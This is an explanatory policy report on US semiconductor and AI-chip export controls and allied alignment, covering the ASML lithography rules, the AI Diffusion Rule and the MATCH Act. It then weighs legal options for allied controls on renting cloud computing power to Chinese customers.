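Chipmakers build a chip in layers, and a lithography machine has to line up each layer with the one below. The alignment error is called "overlay," and a lower figure is better. The 2023 Dutch rule covered machines with an overlay of 1.5 nanometers or less, which left out two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In October 2023 BIS raised its own limit to 2.4 nanometers, which covered both.

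ASML assembles these lithography machines in the Netherlands but uses American parts, including light sources from San Diego. The de minimis rule might have exempted them from US controls, but BIS removed that exemption for machines going to advanced Chinese chip factories, unless the exporting country had put them on its own control list.

In September 2024 the Dutch government listed the two models, and ASML began applying to it for export licenses instead of to the US government. This gave BIS a control with a much firmer legal basis, since the Dutch were regulating their own exports, but it also let the Dutch approve sales that BIS would have refused.

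The Dutch government said it had acted based on its own assessment of the security risks. But it adopted a control on the same machines over which BIS had just claimed jurisdiction, which is good evidence that the American rule influenced its decision.

### The 2024 exception for equivalent controls

In September 2024 BIS offered a similar bargain to a larger group. Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Implements Export Controls on Semiconductor, Additive Manufacturing, and Quantum Computing Items* (2024) explains that BIS combined new worldwide license requirements with an exception for partners that had comparable controls. Under License Exception Implemented Export Controls (IEC), an American company does not need a license to ship a listed quantum computer to a country that controls the same item. BIS can then rely on that country's officials to decide whether the computer may go on to China.

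CSIS counted 11 countries in the scheme (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) and 24 technologies. Not every country qualified for every technology, because a country gets easier access to an American product by controlling that product itself.

The exception probably did more to reward cooperation than to cause it. France had imposed controls on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors in February 2024, and Britain, Canada, Italy and Spain introduced similar controls before BIS published its rule on September 6. The Netherlands and Japan followed within two days, too quickly to have been responding to the rule. Most of these governments had already discussed the same items in the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia had blocked controls on them.

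### Exemptions from the foreign direct product rule

South Korea's experience in 2022 is clearer evidence that an exemption can change a government's behavior. After Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS applied new foreign direct product rules to goods bound for Russia, but exempted countries that had promised similar controls. South Korea was not on the first list, so its companies might have needed US permission to sell Korean-made electronics to Russia. Within about two weeks, South Korea agreed to align its controls and BIS agreed to exempt it.

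South Korea opposed the invasion anyway, and Russia was a small market for it, so the threat may have affected how fast the government acted more than what it eventually did. The same threat would be less persuasive in the case of China, which buys far more from South Korea.

BIS used exemptions again in December 2024, when it extended the rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment bound for China. It exempted equipment exported from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, but not from South Korea, Taiwan, Malaysia or Singapore. A Japanese company could therefore ship a machine from Japan without an American license but might need one to ship the same model from its factory in Malaysia.

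This exemption did not require strictly equivalent controls. Japan and the Netherlands qualified even though neither had copied the broad American control on supplying advanced Chinese factories. BIS accepted narrower coverage to avoid a dispute with the two allies whose cooperation mattered most.

### The EU's 2025 list

National controls are easy to get around within the EU because goods move freely between its members. CSIS reports that Valdis Dombrovskis, a European Commission vice-president, warned in 2024 that a company could move goods from a country that controls them to one that does not, and export them from there. If France controlled a quantum computer and a neighboring member did not, a buyer could take it across the border and ship it to China from there.

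In September 2025 the European Commission largely closed this gap by adding many of the items blocked in Wassenaar to the common EU list. They include quantum computers, machines that deposit and etch the layers of a chip, industrial 3D printers and certain advanced computing circuits. The new controls took effect that November.

EU law ties the common control list to commitments that member states have made in international regimes. In May 2025, EU governments sent the other Wassenaar members a declaration that apparently provided such a commitment without needing Russia's consent.

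The update is the best recent example of countries matching controls without an American threat, since 27 countries adopted the same list at once. But national authorities still decide license applications, so two of them can treat the same Chinese buyer differently.

### Why servicing is different

Advanced chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates, so a ban on servicing would affect machines that Chinese factories already own, including those they bought before any controls began.

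American law has restricted the servicing of chipmaking equipment in China since October 2022 through its controls on US persons. ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its Dutch engineers could continue. The United States later asked the Netherlands and Japan to restrict servicing more broadly. American lawmakers were still seeking a ban in December 2026, which suggests that neither ally had agreed to one.

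The Dutch had less reason to give way on servicing than on the two ASML models. By listing the models, they replaced an American license requirement with a Dutch one. No comparable American rule covered Dutch engineers, so a Dutch servicing ban would have made ASML lose business without freeing it from any American requirement.

Both countries also had to consider Chinese retaliation. In September 2024 Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had warned Japan of severe economic consequences if it further restricted sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. Toyota reportedly feared losing access to Chinese minerals. In terms of the earlier example, China added a penalty for restricting that partly offset the American penalty for selling.

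### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. It used access to AI chips as the reward and divided the world into three tiers:

- The first tier contained the United States and 18 allies and partners, such as Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which faced few limits on chips.
- The second tier contained most other countries. BIS capped the computing power that each could import, apart from small orders and specially authorized data centers.
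- The third tier contained Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, which BIS largely cut off.

The basic cap for a second-tier country was 790 million TPP through 2027. At 15,832 TPP each, this was enough for about 49,900 H100s:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 49,899

According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a government could double its cap, to as many as 100,000 advanced chips, by signing an agreement that aligned its export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. The American company xAI had already put twice that number of chips in a single data center.

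This was a side payment like the one in the example, but the ranking offended countries whose cooperation the United States wanted. Only 10 of the EU's 27 members were in the first tier. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the second, even though it applied the same EU list of dual-use goods as Germany. A German company could move chips to Poland freely under EU law but might need an American license. The European Commission objected that chip sales to EU countries were an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

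BIS gave exporters 120 days, until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. Two days before the deadline, the new administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration complained that the rule harmed relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status", as quoted by Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risks.

The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months. In February 2026, BIS sent the White House's regulatory office a draft that was expected to repeal parts of the rule, but it withdrew the draft in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). On November 19, 2026, BIS removed most of the rule, including its controls on AI model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for advanced computing manufacturing.

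### What the ranking shows

BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule before most of it applied, so it never became clear whether governments would align their controls to get more chips. The protests show only that allies resented the ranking. A government that expected the next president to drop the rule also had little reason to sign anything.

An exemption gives a country an incentive only if the country knows how to earn it. The Dutch needed only to add ASML's two models to a list, but Poland had no similarly clear way into the first tier. BIS may have had good reasons to treat Poland differently from Germany, such as weaker enforcement in Poland, but it did not publish criteria that Poland could meet.

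Some ranking of countries is hard to avoid, because the risk of smuggling differs between them. BIS still singles out five countries in its November 2026 rule. That offends fewer governments than a second tier of more than 100 countries, but BIS has not said how a country can get off the new list either.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, would turn the threat behind these exemptions into law. It covers chipmaking equipment, not AI chips. The bill that Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced in April 2026, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), would work like this:

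1. Within 60 days, American officials identify the equipment and the Chinese factories that the controls should cover. They also start negotiating with allies that make such equipment.
2. After 150 days, they either certify to Congress that every one of these allies has adopted equivalent controls or name those that have not.
3. If any ally has not, they extend American jurisdiction over equipment exported from the countries they named. They also require a license for servicing at the listed factories and refuse to grant it.
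4. If an ally adopts the controls later, they may lift the American ones for that country. They must bring them back within 60 days of finding that the ally has seriously weakened its own.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8 on April 22, according to American Compass, a conservative group that supports it. Baumgartner's June version for the annual defense bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), was softer in several ways:

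| | April bill | June amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to act | 150 days | 240 days |
| Possible extension | 90 days | 60 days |
| Sales to listed Chinese factories | Denied | Presumed denied |
| Servicing at those factories | Denied | License required |

The June version was tougher on allies in one respect, because it let officials remove the exemptions that countries such as Japan and the Netherlands had. It also required officials to consider whether China already makes comparable equipment in large volumes. This test is sensible because a control does little if Chinese factories can buy comparable machines at home.

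Both versions let officials restrict what foreign companies do with American components. The June version mentions the deep ultraviolet light sources used in lithography. BIS could allow a San Diego factory to ship light sources to ASML on the condition that they not go into machines for China. Such a condition would make the threat easier to carry out. It would also be easier to defend legally, because BIS would be controlling goods as they leave the United States.

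Supporters say the bill would also be fair to American companies. Senator Pete Ricketts, a sponsor of the Senate version, complains in the Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* that the present arrangement "puts American companies last" because American restrictions are stronger than those of close allies. His complaint fits the case of the Shanghai factory's cleaning machine.

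ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* argues that a statute would make the controls almost impossible for an administration to change. This is an exaggeration, since both versions of the bill expire after five years. Still, allies would find a threat written into law more credible than one a president could trade away. Officials would, however, have less room to accept a partial match, which is how the Dutch and Japanese controls came about.

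### Resistance from allies

In November 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the MATCH Act went "way too far" (Stan 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). He said the Dutch government would ask the American administration not to enforce the act if Congress passed it. Stan calls this a sharp turn, because the Netherlands had mostly given in to American pressure before.

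Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Germany has a stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. The EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed".

The Dutch company ASML gets about a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). An earlier IO+ article, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. The Dutch have already controlled the machines they consider most dangerous, so they may see less security benefit in restricting the rest. A threat that got them to restrict two models may not be enough to make them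 give up most of the Chinese market.

ASML's need for American light sources also weakens Sjoerdsma's position. The Dutch government can ask BIS not to enforce the law, but ASML would probably have to comply whatever its government said, unless the EU offered to replace those parts or retaliated against the United States.

### Where the bills stand

The negotiated text of the annual defense bill, released on December 8, 2026, includes the MATCH Act and two other chip bills, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Hours earlier, a Democratic senator's remarks had suggested that the MATCH Act might be delayed until 2027. The defense bill was due before the House Rules Committee on December 9 and still needed final votes in both chambers. Bloomberg expected Congress to pass the new export controls within days.

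The other two bills put less direct pressure on allies. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months, as Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The Chip Security Act targets smuggling, and the version introduced in 2025 would have required advanced chips to include a way to verify their location.

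### Does backfilling happen?

A classic case dates from the period of the Soviet pipeline dispute. By its own account, the American company Caterpillar had about 85% of the Soviet market for large pipelaying machines in the late 1970s, and its Japanese rival Komatsu about 15%. After American controls made Caterpillar an unreliable supplier, the shares roughly reversed. Caterpillar had a reason to blame the controls, but the case is persuasive because the two companies sold similar machines to the same buyer and only Caterpillar faced restrictions.

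The evidence for chipmaking equipment is harder to interpret. Between its 2023 and 2024 fiscal years, China's share of Tokyo Electron's sales rose from about a quarter to more than 40%. China's share also rose at its American competitors, from 26% to 42% at Lam Research and from 27% to 37% at Applied Materials, so Tokyo Electron's increase is weak evidence of backfilling. Chinese companies were buying machines for older types of chips, which the controls mostly did not cover, and stockpiling in case of new restrictions. Other customers were also spending less.

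In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that five leading toolmakers from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had combined sales to China of $38 billion in 2024, up 66% from 2022. It also found that differences between the three countries' rules had let foreign toolmakers supply Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not. This is fairly good evidence that some backfilling took place, but the sales total does not show how much because it includes sales by the American companies.

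ASML's machines allow a better comparison of tight and loose controls. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship its most advanced machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, to China, and no Chinese factory is known to have bought one. The older deep ultraviolet machines faced later and weaker controls. FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for the MATCH Act, says China imported hundreds of them and used repeated exposures to make advanced logic chips. Huawei sold a phone with a Chinese-made seven-nanometer chip in 2023. This shows how much a gap in allied controls can matter, but not that ASML took sales from an American company, since it has no American competitor in either type of machine.

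Delay also weakens a matched control. The Dutch announced their restrictions in March 2023, but ASML could still deliver some of the affected machines under existing licenses until the end of that year. The MATCH Act states that Chinese companies could stockpile equipment while allies negotiate.

### What controls cost American suppliers

The New York Fed study discussed earlier also measured the cost to American suppliers when BIS restricted their Chinese customers. Around the dates of the restrictions, the average supplier lost about 2.5% of its market value, or $857 million, beyond what market movements would predict. The losses totaled about $130 billion. Affected suppliers' profitability and employment also fell relative to those of other companies.

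This is good evidence that the controls hurt suppliers, because the dates let the researchers separate the effect of the controls from general market trends. But share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual events. In October 2022 Lam Research predicted that the new rules would cost it $2 billion to $2.5 billion in sales the following year. Its Chinese sales still grew from about $4.5 billion in fiscal 2023 to about $6.3 billion in fiscal 2024. Lam might have sold even more without the controls, but the forecast was a poor guide to its total business in China.

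Controls on AI chips have caused larger losses at a single company. When the United States began requiring licenses in April 2025 for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China, Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in one quarter and said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion worth. Matching controls by allies can keep an American toolmaker from losing orders to Tokyo Electron, but they would not have prevented Nvidia's losses. Its main competitor in China was Huawei, and allied controls cannot stop a Chinese company from replacing an American one at home.

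## What would allies need to adopt matching controls on cloud computing?

Most allies would need new legal powers, because their export laws cover goods, software and technology that leave the country but not the rental of a chip that stays in it. They would also have to agree on who counts as a Chinese customer and how to add up what one customer rents in several countries. Japan and Britain could probably act fastest. The Southeast Asian countries that host data centers matter more, because so many Chinese companies rent chips there, but Malaysia and Singapore have so far told companies to respect the American rule without writing their own.

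### Is renting a chip an export under EU law?

Suppose a data center in Frankfurt rents 1,000 H100s to an AI company in Beijing. Three terms in Regulation 2021/821, the EU's dual-use law, might apply.

"Export" covers goods that leave the EU and software or technology that someone sends abroad electronically or makes available there. The chips stay in Frankfurt, and the EU control list has no entry for the trained model that the customer downloads. There could be a controlled export if the operator also let the customer use listed software, such as certain chip design tools.

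"Technical assistance" is a closer fit. The definition covers repairs, development, testing and similar support, as well as "any other technical service", which could plausibly include running a customer's program. But the operator needs a license only if the assistance concerns a listed item that may be for weapons of mass destruction or certain military purposes. Training a chatbot for a Beijing company does not meet that condition.

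"Brokering" means arranging deals that move listed items from one non-EU country to another, so renting out chips through the cloud isn't brokering because the chips don't move. A German agent who arranged a shipment of H100s from Taiwan to Malaysia could be a broker, but whether the agent needed a license would again depend on whether the chips were for a weapons or military purpose.

The European Commission added quantum computers to the EU control list, but it cannot cover cloud computing the same way, because a list entry controls exports of an item and not its use within the EU. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the dual-use regulation. Their last overhaul of it took from 2016 to 2021. Sanctions would be quicker, but every member state would have to agree.

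Individual members can act alone to some extent. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act, for example, lets the government restrict services to foreign customers to protect essential security interests. If Germany did so, the Beijing company could rent computing power in a neighboring country instead.

### Britain, Japan and Malaysia

Britain's Export Control Act 2002 lets ministers control technical assistance, which it defines broadly as services that can help someone develop, produce or use goods or technology. Ministers have used this power mainly against weapons programs. They could perhaps extend it to cloud computing by order, without a new act, but no court has decided whether renting out a chip counts as technical assistance.

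Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires permission to give foreigners listed technology, but renting them computing power does not transfer that technology. The law also lets the government require permission for other services to non-residents if this is necessary to carry out a treaty or contribute to international efforts for peace. Japan used its powers over services in 2022 to restrict accounting and management consulting for Russia. Officials could argue that an agreed allied control on computing power is also an international effort for peace. The law would still leave a large gap, because a Beijing company's Tokyo subsidiary counts as a resident of Japan.

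Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers exports, transit, transshipment and brokering. In November 2026, journalists asked the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, about Speedmatrix, the Malaysian unit of the cloud company Megaspeed. He said he could not see what law would apply if the company had bought chips for its own data centers, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). His government is considering a law to monitor data centers, and wants anyone planning a data center to disclose its operator, location and number of chips. Disclosure would help officials enforce a control on renting computing power, but would not itself restrict renting.

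| | Does export law cover an ordinary rental? | Quickest route to a control |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No | Sanctions, if all members agree |
| Britain | Probably not | A ministerial order under the 2002 act |
| Japan | No | A permission requirement for services to non-residents |
| Malaysia | No | A new law |

The United States is in an awkward position to ask for such laws because it does not control Chinese customers' rental of computing power in its own data centers. Until Congress passes the Remote Access Security Act, an ally could reasonably ask why a cloud provider in Frankfurt should turn away a customer that a provider in Virginia may accept.

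### The supercomputer arrangement

The United States and Japan have restricted remote use of computers before. In the mid-1980s, their companies made nearly all the world's supercomputers, and the two governments agreed to coordinate their controls on sales to other countries. The performance threshold for machines covered by the arrangement rose from 195 million theoretical operations per second in the early 1990s to 1,500 million by 1994.

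A buyer outside a small group of trusted countries had to accept a security plan. It typically required the buyer to guard the machine, use it only for approved work, and log who used it and for how long. The buyer also had to bar users from certain countries and get permission before connecting outside computers. The supplier's staff or government officials could inspect the site and the logs.

India's experience shows what such conditions could do and how a buyer might respond. In the late 1980s, the United States let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but approved only a less powerful model than India wanted and strictly limited its use. Partly in response, India set up its own supercomputer program in 1988 and unveiled a machine called PARAM in 1991. PARAM used processors designed by Inmos, a British company, so India's substitute relied on parts from an American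 ally.

The arrangement is a good precedent for the content of an allied cloud control, because it combined a speed threshold with limits on users and remote access. It is a much weaker precedent for enforcement, because inspectors had to watch only a small number of machines, each with a known owner and a fairly stable group of users. A cloud provider can have thousands of customers and add more every day. Ordinary processors also kept improving, so buyers could get similar performance by linking smaller computers. In 1996 the United States switched to a system that sorted countries into four tiers.

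### Service bans on Russia

The bans on services to Russia apply even when no hardware crosses a border. The EU banned IT consultancy for Russian companies in October 2022. In December 2023 it also banned software for running businesses and designing industrial products. Its October 2025 sanctions package added AI services, high-performance computing services and commercial space-based services for the Russian government and companies established in Russia. In September 2024 the US Treasury began enforcing a ban on providing anyone in Russia with IT consultancy, or with support or cloud services for business management and design software.

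These measures show that the EU can write a law against selling computing power to a particular country's companies, regardless of who made the chips. They ban such sales by default, though national authorities can permit some services. They have no equivalent of the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

Cloud companies do most of the policing by screening their customers. Microsoft, for example, told Russian business customers in early 2024 that it would cut off many of its cloud products because of the EU rules. Member states prosecute violations. For the most serious ones, a 2024 directive requires them to allow fines on companies of at least 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million, far more than Germany's maximum for breaching the Blocking Statute.

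The bans on Russia have faced an easier test than controls on China would. The large American cloud companies had already stopped taking new Russian customers soon after the 2022 invasion, so there was less business left to stop. Russia was also at war with a country that the EU was arming. Unanimous EU support for similar sanctions on China is hard to imagine when the Commission hesitates even to use the Blocking Statute to protect the International Criminal Court.

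### How much computing power should need a license?

Wassenaar's criteria for choosing items ask whether members can describe the item clearly and objectively, and whether buyers can get it elsewhere. TPP does well on clarity, because a provider can calculate it from a data sheet. But a rental also has a duration, which a chip's speed leaves out. Compare 757 H100s for a year, which is just under the American limit, with 10,000 H100s for ten days:

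757 × 24 × 365 = 6,631,320 chip-hours

10,000 × 24 × 10 = 2,400,000 chip-hours

The American control applies to the ten-day rental but not to the year-long one, even though the year-long rental provides almost three times as much computing, and more than twice what DeepSeek needed to train V3. Allies could cover such rentals by also limiting chip-hours over several months.

They would also have to decide whether to add up rentals from different companies. Suppose the Beijing company rents 500 H100s from each of three unrelated providers, in Germany, Japan and Malaysia:

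500 × 15,832 = 7,916,000 TPP in each country

3 × 7,916,000 = 23,748,000 TPP in total

The total is nearly twice the American limit, but no single provider exceeds it or knows about the others. Wassenaar's entry for computers doesn't address this, because it measures one computer at a time. Governments would need a confidential register of large rentals. If providers had to report any covered customer renting more than 1,000,000 TPP (64 or more H100s), a customer would need at least 13 providers to pass 12,000,000 TPP without appearing in the register. Chips split among that many providers would be of little use for training a large model.

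How the limit should change over time depends on its purpose. If governments want to stop customers from reaching a particular dangerous capability, the limit should be based on the computing power that capability requires, and should stay the same or fall as programmers find ways to reach it with less. If they want to keep Chinese companies a certain distance behind the leading laboratories, the limit can rise as those laboratories build larger clusters. Wassenaar reviews its lists every year. A cloud regime could change faster because a new limit can apply to existing contracts, although customers and providers would need some notice.

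### Who counts as a Chinese customer?

To aim cloud computing controls at China, allies would have to disguise their target or break with the Wassenaar Arrangement's practice of agreeing on controls that SIPRI calls "country-agnostic".

The two existing models cover different customers. The EU's ban on Russia applies to customers established there, so a Russian company's subsidiary in Dubai falls outside it unless the subsidiary passes the service on to Russia. The American test is based on where a company is headquartered. This better prevents evasion through subsidiaries, but a founder can escape it by moving the whole company from Beijing to Singapore.

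A more neutral option is to require a license for large rentals to any customer outside a list of friendly countries. Japan used a similar approach for chipmaking equipment. A rental rule like this would give China less of a pretext to retaliate, but an Indian or Brazilian company that rented 1,000 H100s might need permission too.

Allies would probably also want an exemption for their own companies' subsidiaries in China. Read literally, the American test covers a German carmaker's Chinese subsidiary if it has its own headquarters in Shanghai. The EU faced the same problem in Russia and let national authorities approve services for subsidiaries of companies from the EU and partner countries. Wassenaar has no comparable practice, because its lists describe goods and each government makes its own judgments about corporate families.

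### Checking customers and sharing refusals

Wassenaar members have a list of assurances that governments commonly request from buyers of sensitive exports, such as the buyer's identity, the intended use and a promise not to divert the goods. A buyer can usually give these once, but a cloud provider has to keep checking because a customer can add users, resell capacity or change owners every month.

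Ownership records may not be enough. According to Tan (2026), in *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms*, the *New York Times* reported that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data center in Johor belonging to YTL, a Malaysian company. YTL would have seen a Malaysian tenant with a Singaporean parent. If the report is right, a check that stopped there would have missed the Chinese company using the chips. (Renting chips to Chinese companies was generally legal at the time, and Megaspeed says it takes American export law extremely seriously.)

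Allies would therefore have to make resellers identify their own customers, down to the company that ultimately uses the chips. Banks already do something similar when they identify the people behind a shell company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* predicts that the Remote Access Security Act would also require checks like these. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud providers verify the identities of their foreign customers.

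Governments would also have to notify each other of refusals much faster than under Wassenaar, which allows up to 60 days for some notices. A cloud customer that Japan refuses could be training a model in Malaysia within days. Same-day notices would help, as would a rule that other governments wait a few days before approving the same customer.

Host countries will expect the United States to share information with them in return. Singapore's home affairs ministry says that the US Justice Department and the FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the server supplier Super Micro (Ng, 2026, *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*). A government with that experience may be slow to open its companies' customer records to American officials.

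### Three ways to build an allied regime

Allies could write common rules into their national laws, accept each other's licenses, or let the United States exempt countries with equivalent controls. Take the Beijing company with 500 H100s in each of three countries, and assume that every design counts all 1,500 chips together:

| Design | Who decides in Germany? | Who decides in Japan? | Who decides in Malaysia? |
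|---|---|---|---|
| Common rules in national law | Germany | Japan | Malaysia |
| Mutual recognition, with Japan reviewing | Japan | Japan | Japan |
| American rule with exemptions for Germany and Japan | Germany | Japan | United States |

Under common national rules, each of the three providers needs its own license. Germany might refuse while Malaysia approves, and the company could then ask its Malaysian provider for another 500 chips. The governments would have to promise not to undercut each other, which CoCom's veto once prevented. Common national rules have the strongest legal basis, since each country would regulate data centers on its own territory. They could also cover chips made without American technology. But they can take years to adopt, because every legislature has to act.

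Mutual recognition is simpler for the company. Its Japanese provider applies for all 1,500 chips, and the other two countries accept Japan's decision. In the EU, an export license for goods issued by one member state is already valid in all the others. But customers may look for the most lenient authority. If the country with the largest rental decides, the company can move a single chip from Germany to Malaysia and have Malaysia review the whole arrangement.

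The American rule with exemptions could start soonest, because the United States already has a rule and has granted similar exemptions for quantum computers and chipmaking equipment. BIS would still have to change its counting method, since the present rule does not combine totals from separate providers. Germany and Japan would make their own decisions once Washington accepted their laws as equivalent. Malaysia would have an incentive to adopt such a law, but BIS would decide whether the law qualified and could later withdraw the exemption.

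Exemptions would probably come first, and common national rules would gradually replace them. The Dutch similarly took over the American control on ASML's two older models, which let ASML deal with its own government instead of BIS. But a Malaysian operator would gain little if it still had to apply to BIS for every new chip, so an exemption would also have to cover Malaysia's separate license requirement.

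### How the host countries reacted

Malaysia has more to lose from matching controls than most countries. It has attracted nearly $100 billion in data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Mustaffa's *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) puts investment in data centers and cloud computing at 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) in the first nine months of 2026. In the AsiaOne article, Johari says that operators should comply with the American rule.

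The Malaysian government has asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the rules on services to third parties. It plans to notify all 117 approved data center projects once it has official details, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions* (2026). Tan reports that the government is also preparing an advisory for operators about companies on American blacklists.

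Some of the economic damage came before the rule. On November 13, three days before BIS announced it, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported bankers' estimates that about half of financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled. Lenders were apparently reacting to the smuggling allegations and expecting new controls. This is good evidence that uncertainty alone can stop projects, but it makes the rule's own cost hard to measure.

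Singapore has tried to use its cooperation with the United States to secure access to AI computing power. *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'* (Ang, 2026) cites a government spokesperson's statement that Singapore does not condone companies using it to get around other countries' laws. The digital minister, Josephine Teo, wants legitimate businesses to keep "trusted access" to AI infrastructure. AsiaOne reports that on December 1 Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, praised Singapore's cooperation and said he wanted it to shape the standard for trusted AI data centers. But Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has said that Singapore is not there to enforce other countries' export controls. The two governments could reconcile these positions with a standard that Singapore enforces as its own law, if they can agree on what makes a data center trusted.

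Assessments of how the US chip curbs would affect Thailand differ. The central bank expected a limited impact, according to Thailand Business News' *Bank of Thailand Sees Limited Impact from US AI Chip Curbs* (2026). Two weeks later, Thailand Business News' *US AI Chip Curbs Test Thailand’s Data Centre Pipeline and Regional Lenders* (2026), an article about the data center boom across Southeast Asia, put the share of capacity linked to China at between 32% and 63%. That range is too wide to settle the question, and "linked" could mean anything from a Chinese investor to a Chinese tenant. The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026) also raises the concern that the exclusion for American companies could put other cloud companies in Thailand at a disadvantage.

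Indonesia's government has good reason to ask what it would gain from further alignment, since its trade agreement with the United States did not keep Indonesia off the list of five.

Brazil's government began to assess the rule's impact, according to *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026). *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil* (Queiroz, 2026) reports that the rule could affect private data centers that benefit from Redata, an incentive program, and the federal government's purchase of a supercomputer. According to *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026), BIS never explained why it included Brazil, and the most likely reason is a project in the port of Pecém, where a TikTok data center is planned. If so, the choice is odd, because TikTok's main product is a recommender system, the only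 use exempt from the control on renting.

### What the large players want

American officials want to keep selling chips abroad while excluding Chinese AI companies from the largest clusters. Helberg has said that "trustworthy entities will continue to get access to American technology". A host country that cooperates can therefore hope to keep its access, but the United States decides who is trustworthy.

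China has asked Washington to settle the dispute through talks. *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its commerce ministry also said the rule contradicts agreements between the two presidents and puts the global chip supply at risk. SIPRI notes that the current American administration has used export controls as leverage in trade talks with China. An ally could therefore pass an unpopular law and anger Beijing, only for Washington to drop its own rule in exchange for rare earths. An American commitment to consult allies before easing the rule would reduce that risk.

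Cloud companies' interests differ. American companies dislike broad licensing, and Oracle campaigned against the AI Diffusion Rule, arguing that it would hand business to Chinese competitors. But American companies benefit from the November rule because it excludes them. Asian companies with Chinese tenants would prefer no control. A European company with few Chinese customers might welcome a common standard, because suppliers already question whom it serves and a license from its own government would help it answer them.

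### Objections to an allied regime

The sovereignty objection is strongest against American rules with exemptions, because host countries must satisfy a foreign agency. Allies could meet most of this objection by passing their own laws. But a government that copied every American revision would have the legal right to regulate and little real choice, which is the problem with Malaysia's promise to align with "all" American controls. A regime with its own technical meetings and a vote on the threshold would be easier to defend in parliament. It would also be slower, and if every member had a veto, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a single member could block changes.

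Lost revenue depends on whether someone else wants the chips. Suppose an operator charges $2 an hour for an H100 and loses a Chinese customer that rents 1,000:

1,000 × 24 × 365 × $2 = $17,520,000 a year

If the provider finds new tenants for 80% of the chips at the same price, it loses about $3.5 million. Strong demand for AI computing makes that plausible for a general cloud company. It is much less plausible for a data center in Johor whose owner borrowed money to build it for one Chinese tenant. Allies could reduce the loss by allowing a long transition for existing contracts, though the tenant could use the extra time to finish training.

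Privacy need not be a major obstacle, because a provider does not have to read its customers' data. It needs to know who its large customers are and how many chips they use, which it mostly knows already for billing. Privacy would be a bigger problem if allies copied the American exception for recommender systems, which is hard to check without looking at the customer's work. A law without exceptions for particular programs would protect privacy better but restrict more harmless business.

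Chinese retaliation is the most serious objection for a small host country. SIPRI describes how China used export controls to punish Japan for its prime minister's remarks about Taiwan and restricted supplies to certain European companies. Chinese law also allows penalties for those who help carry out foreign measures. If allies acted together, China would find it harder to punish them all, but it could still single out one. Allies could promise to share scarce minerals or compensate a member that suffers retaliation. Without such a promise, a host such as Malaysia would bear much of the risk of a control that mainly benefits US security.

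Critics also warn that Chinese companies will switch to Chinese chips. India's PARAM supercomputer is evidence for this, and the Chinese government was encouraging domestic chips long before the November rule. Supporters can reply that designing a processor is easier than making millions of them, and that the controls on chipmaking equipment limit how many Huawei can produce. If Huawei overcomes that limit, hosts could install its chips for their Chinese tenants. An allied law that counted TPP regardless of a chip's origin would cover those data centers too, but a government would struggle to explain why a Chinese company may not rent a Chinese chip.
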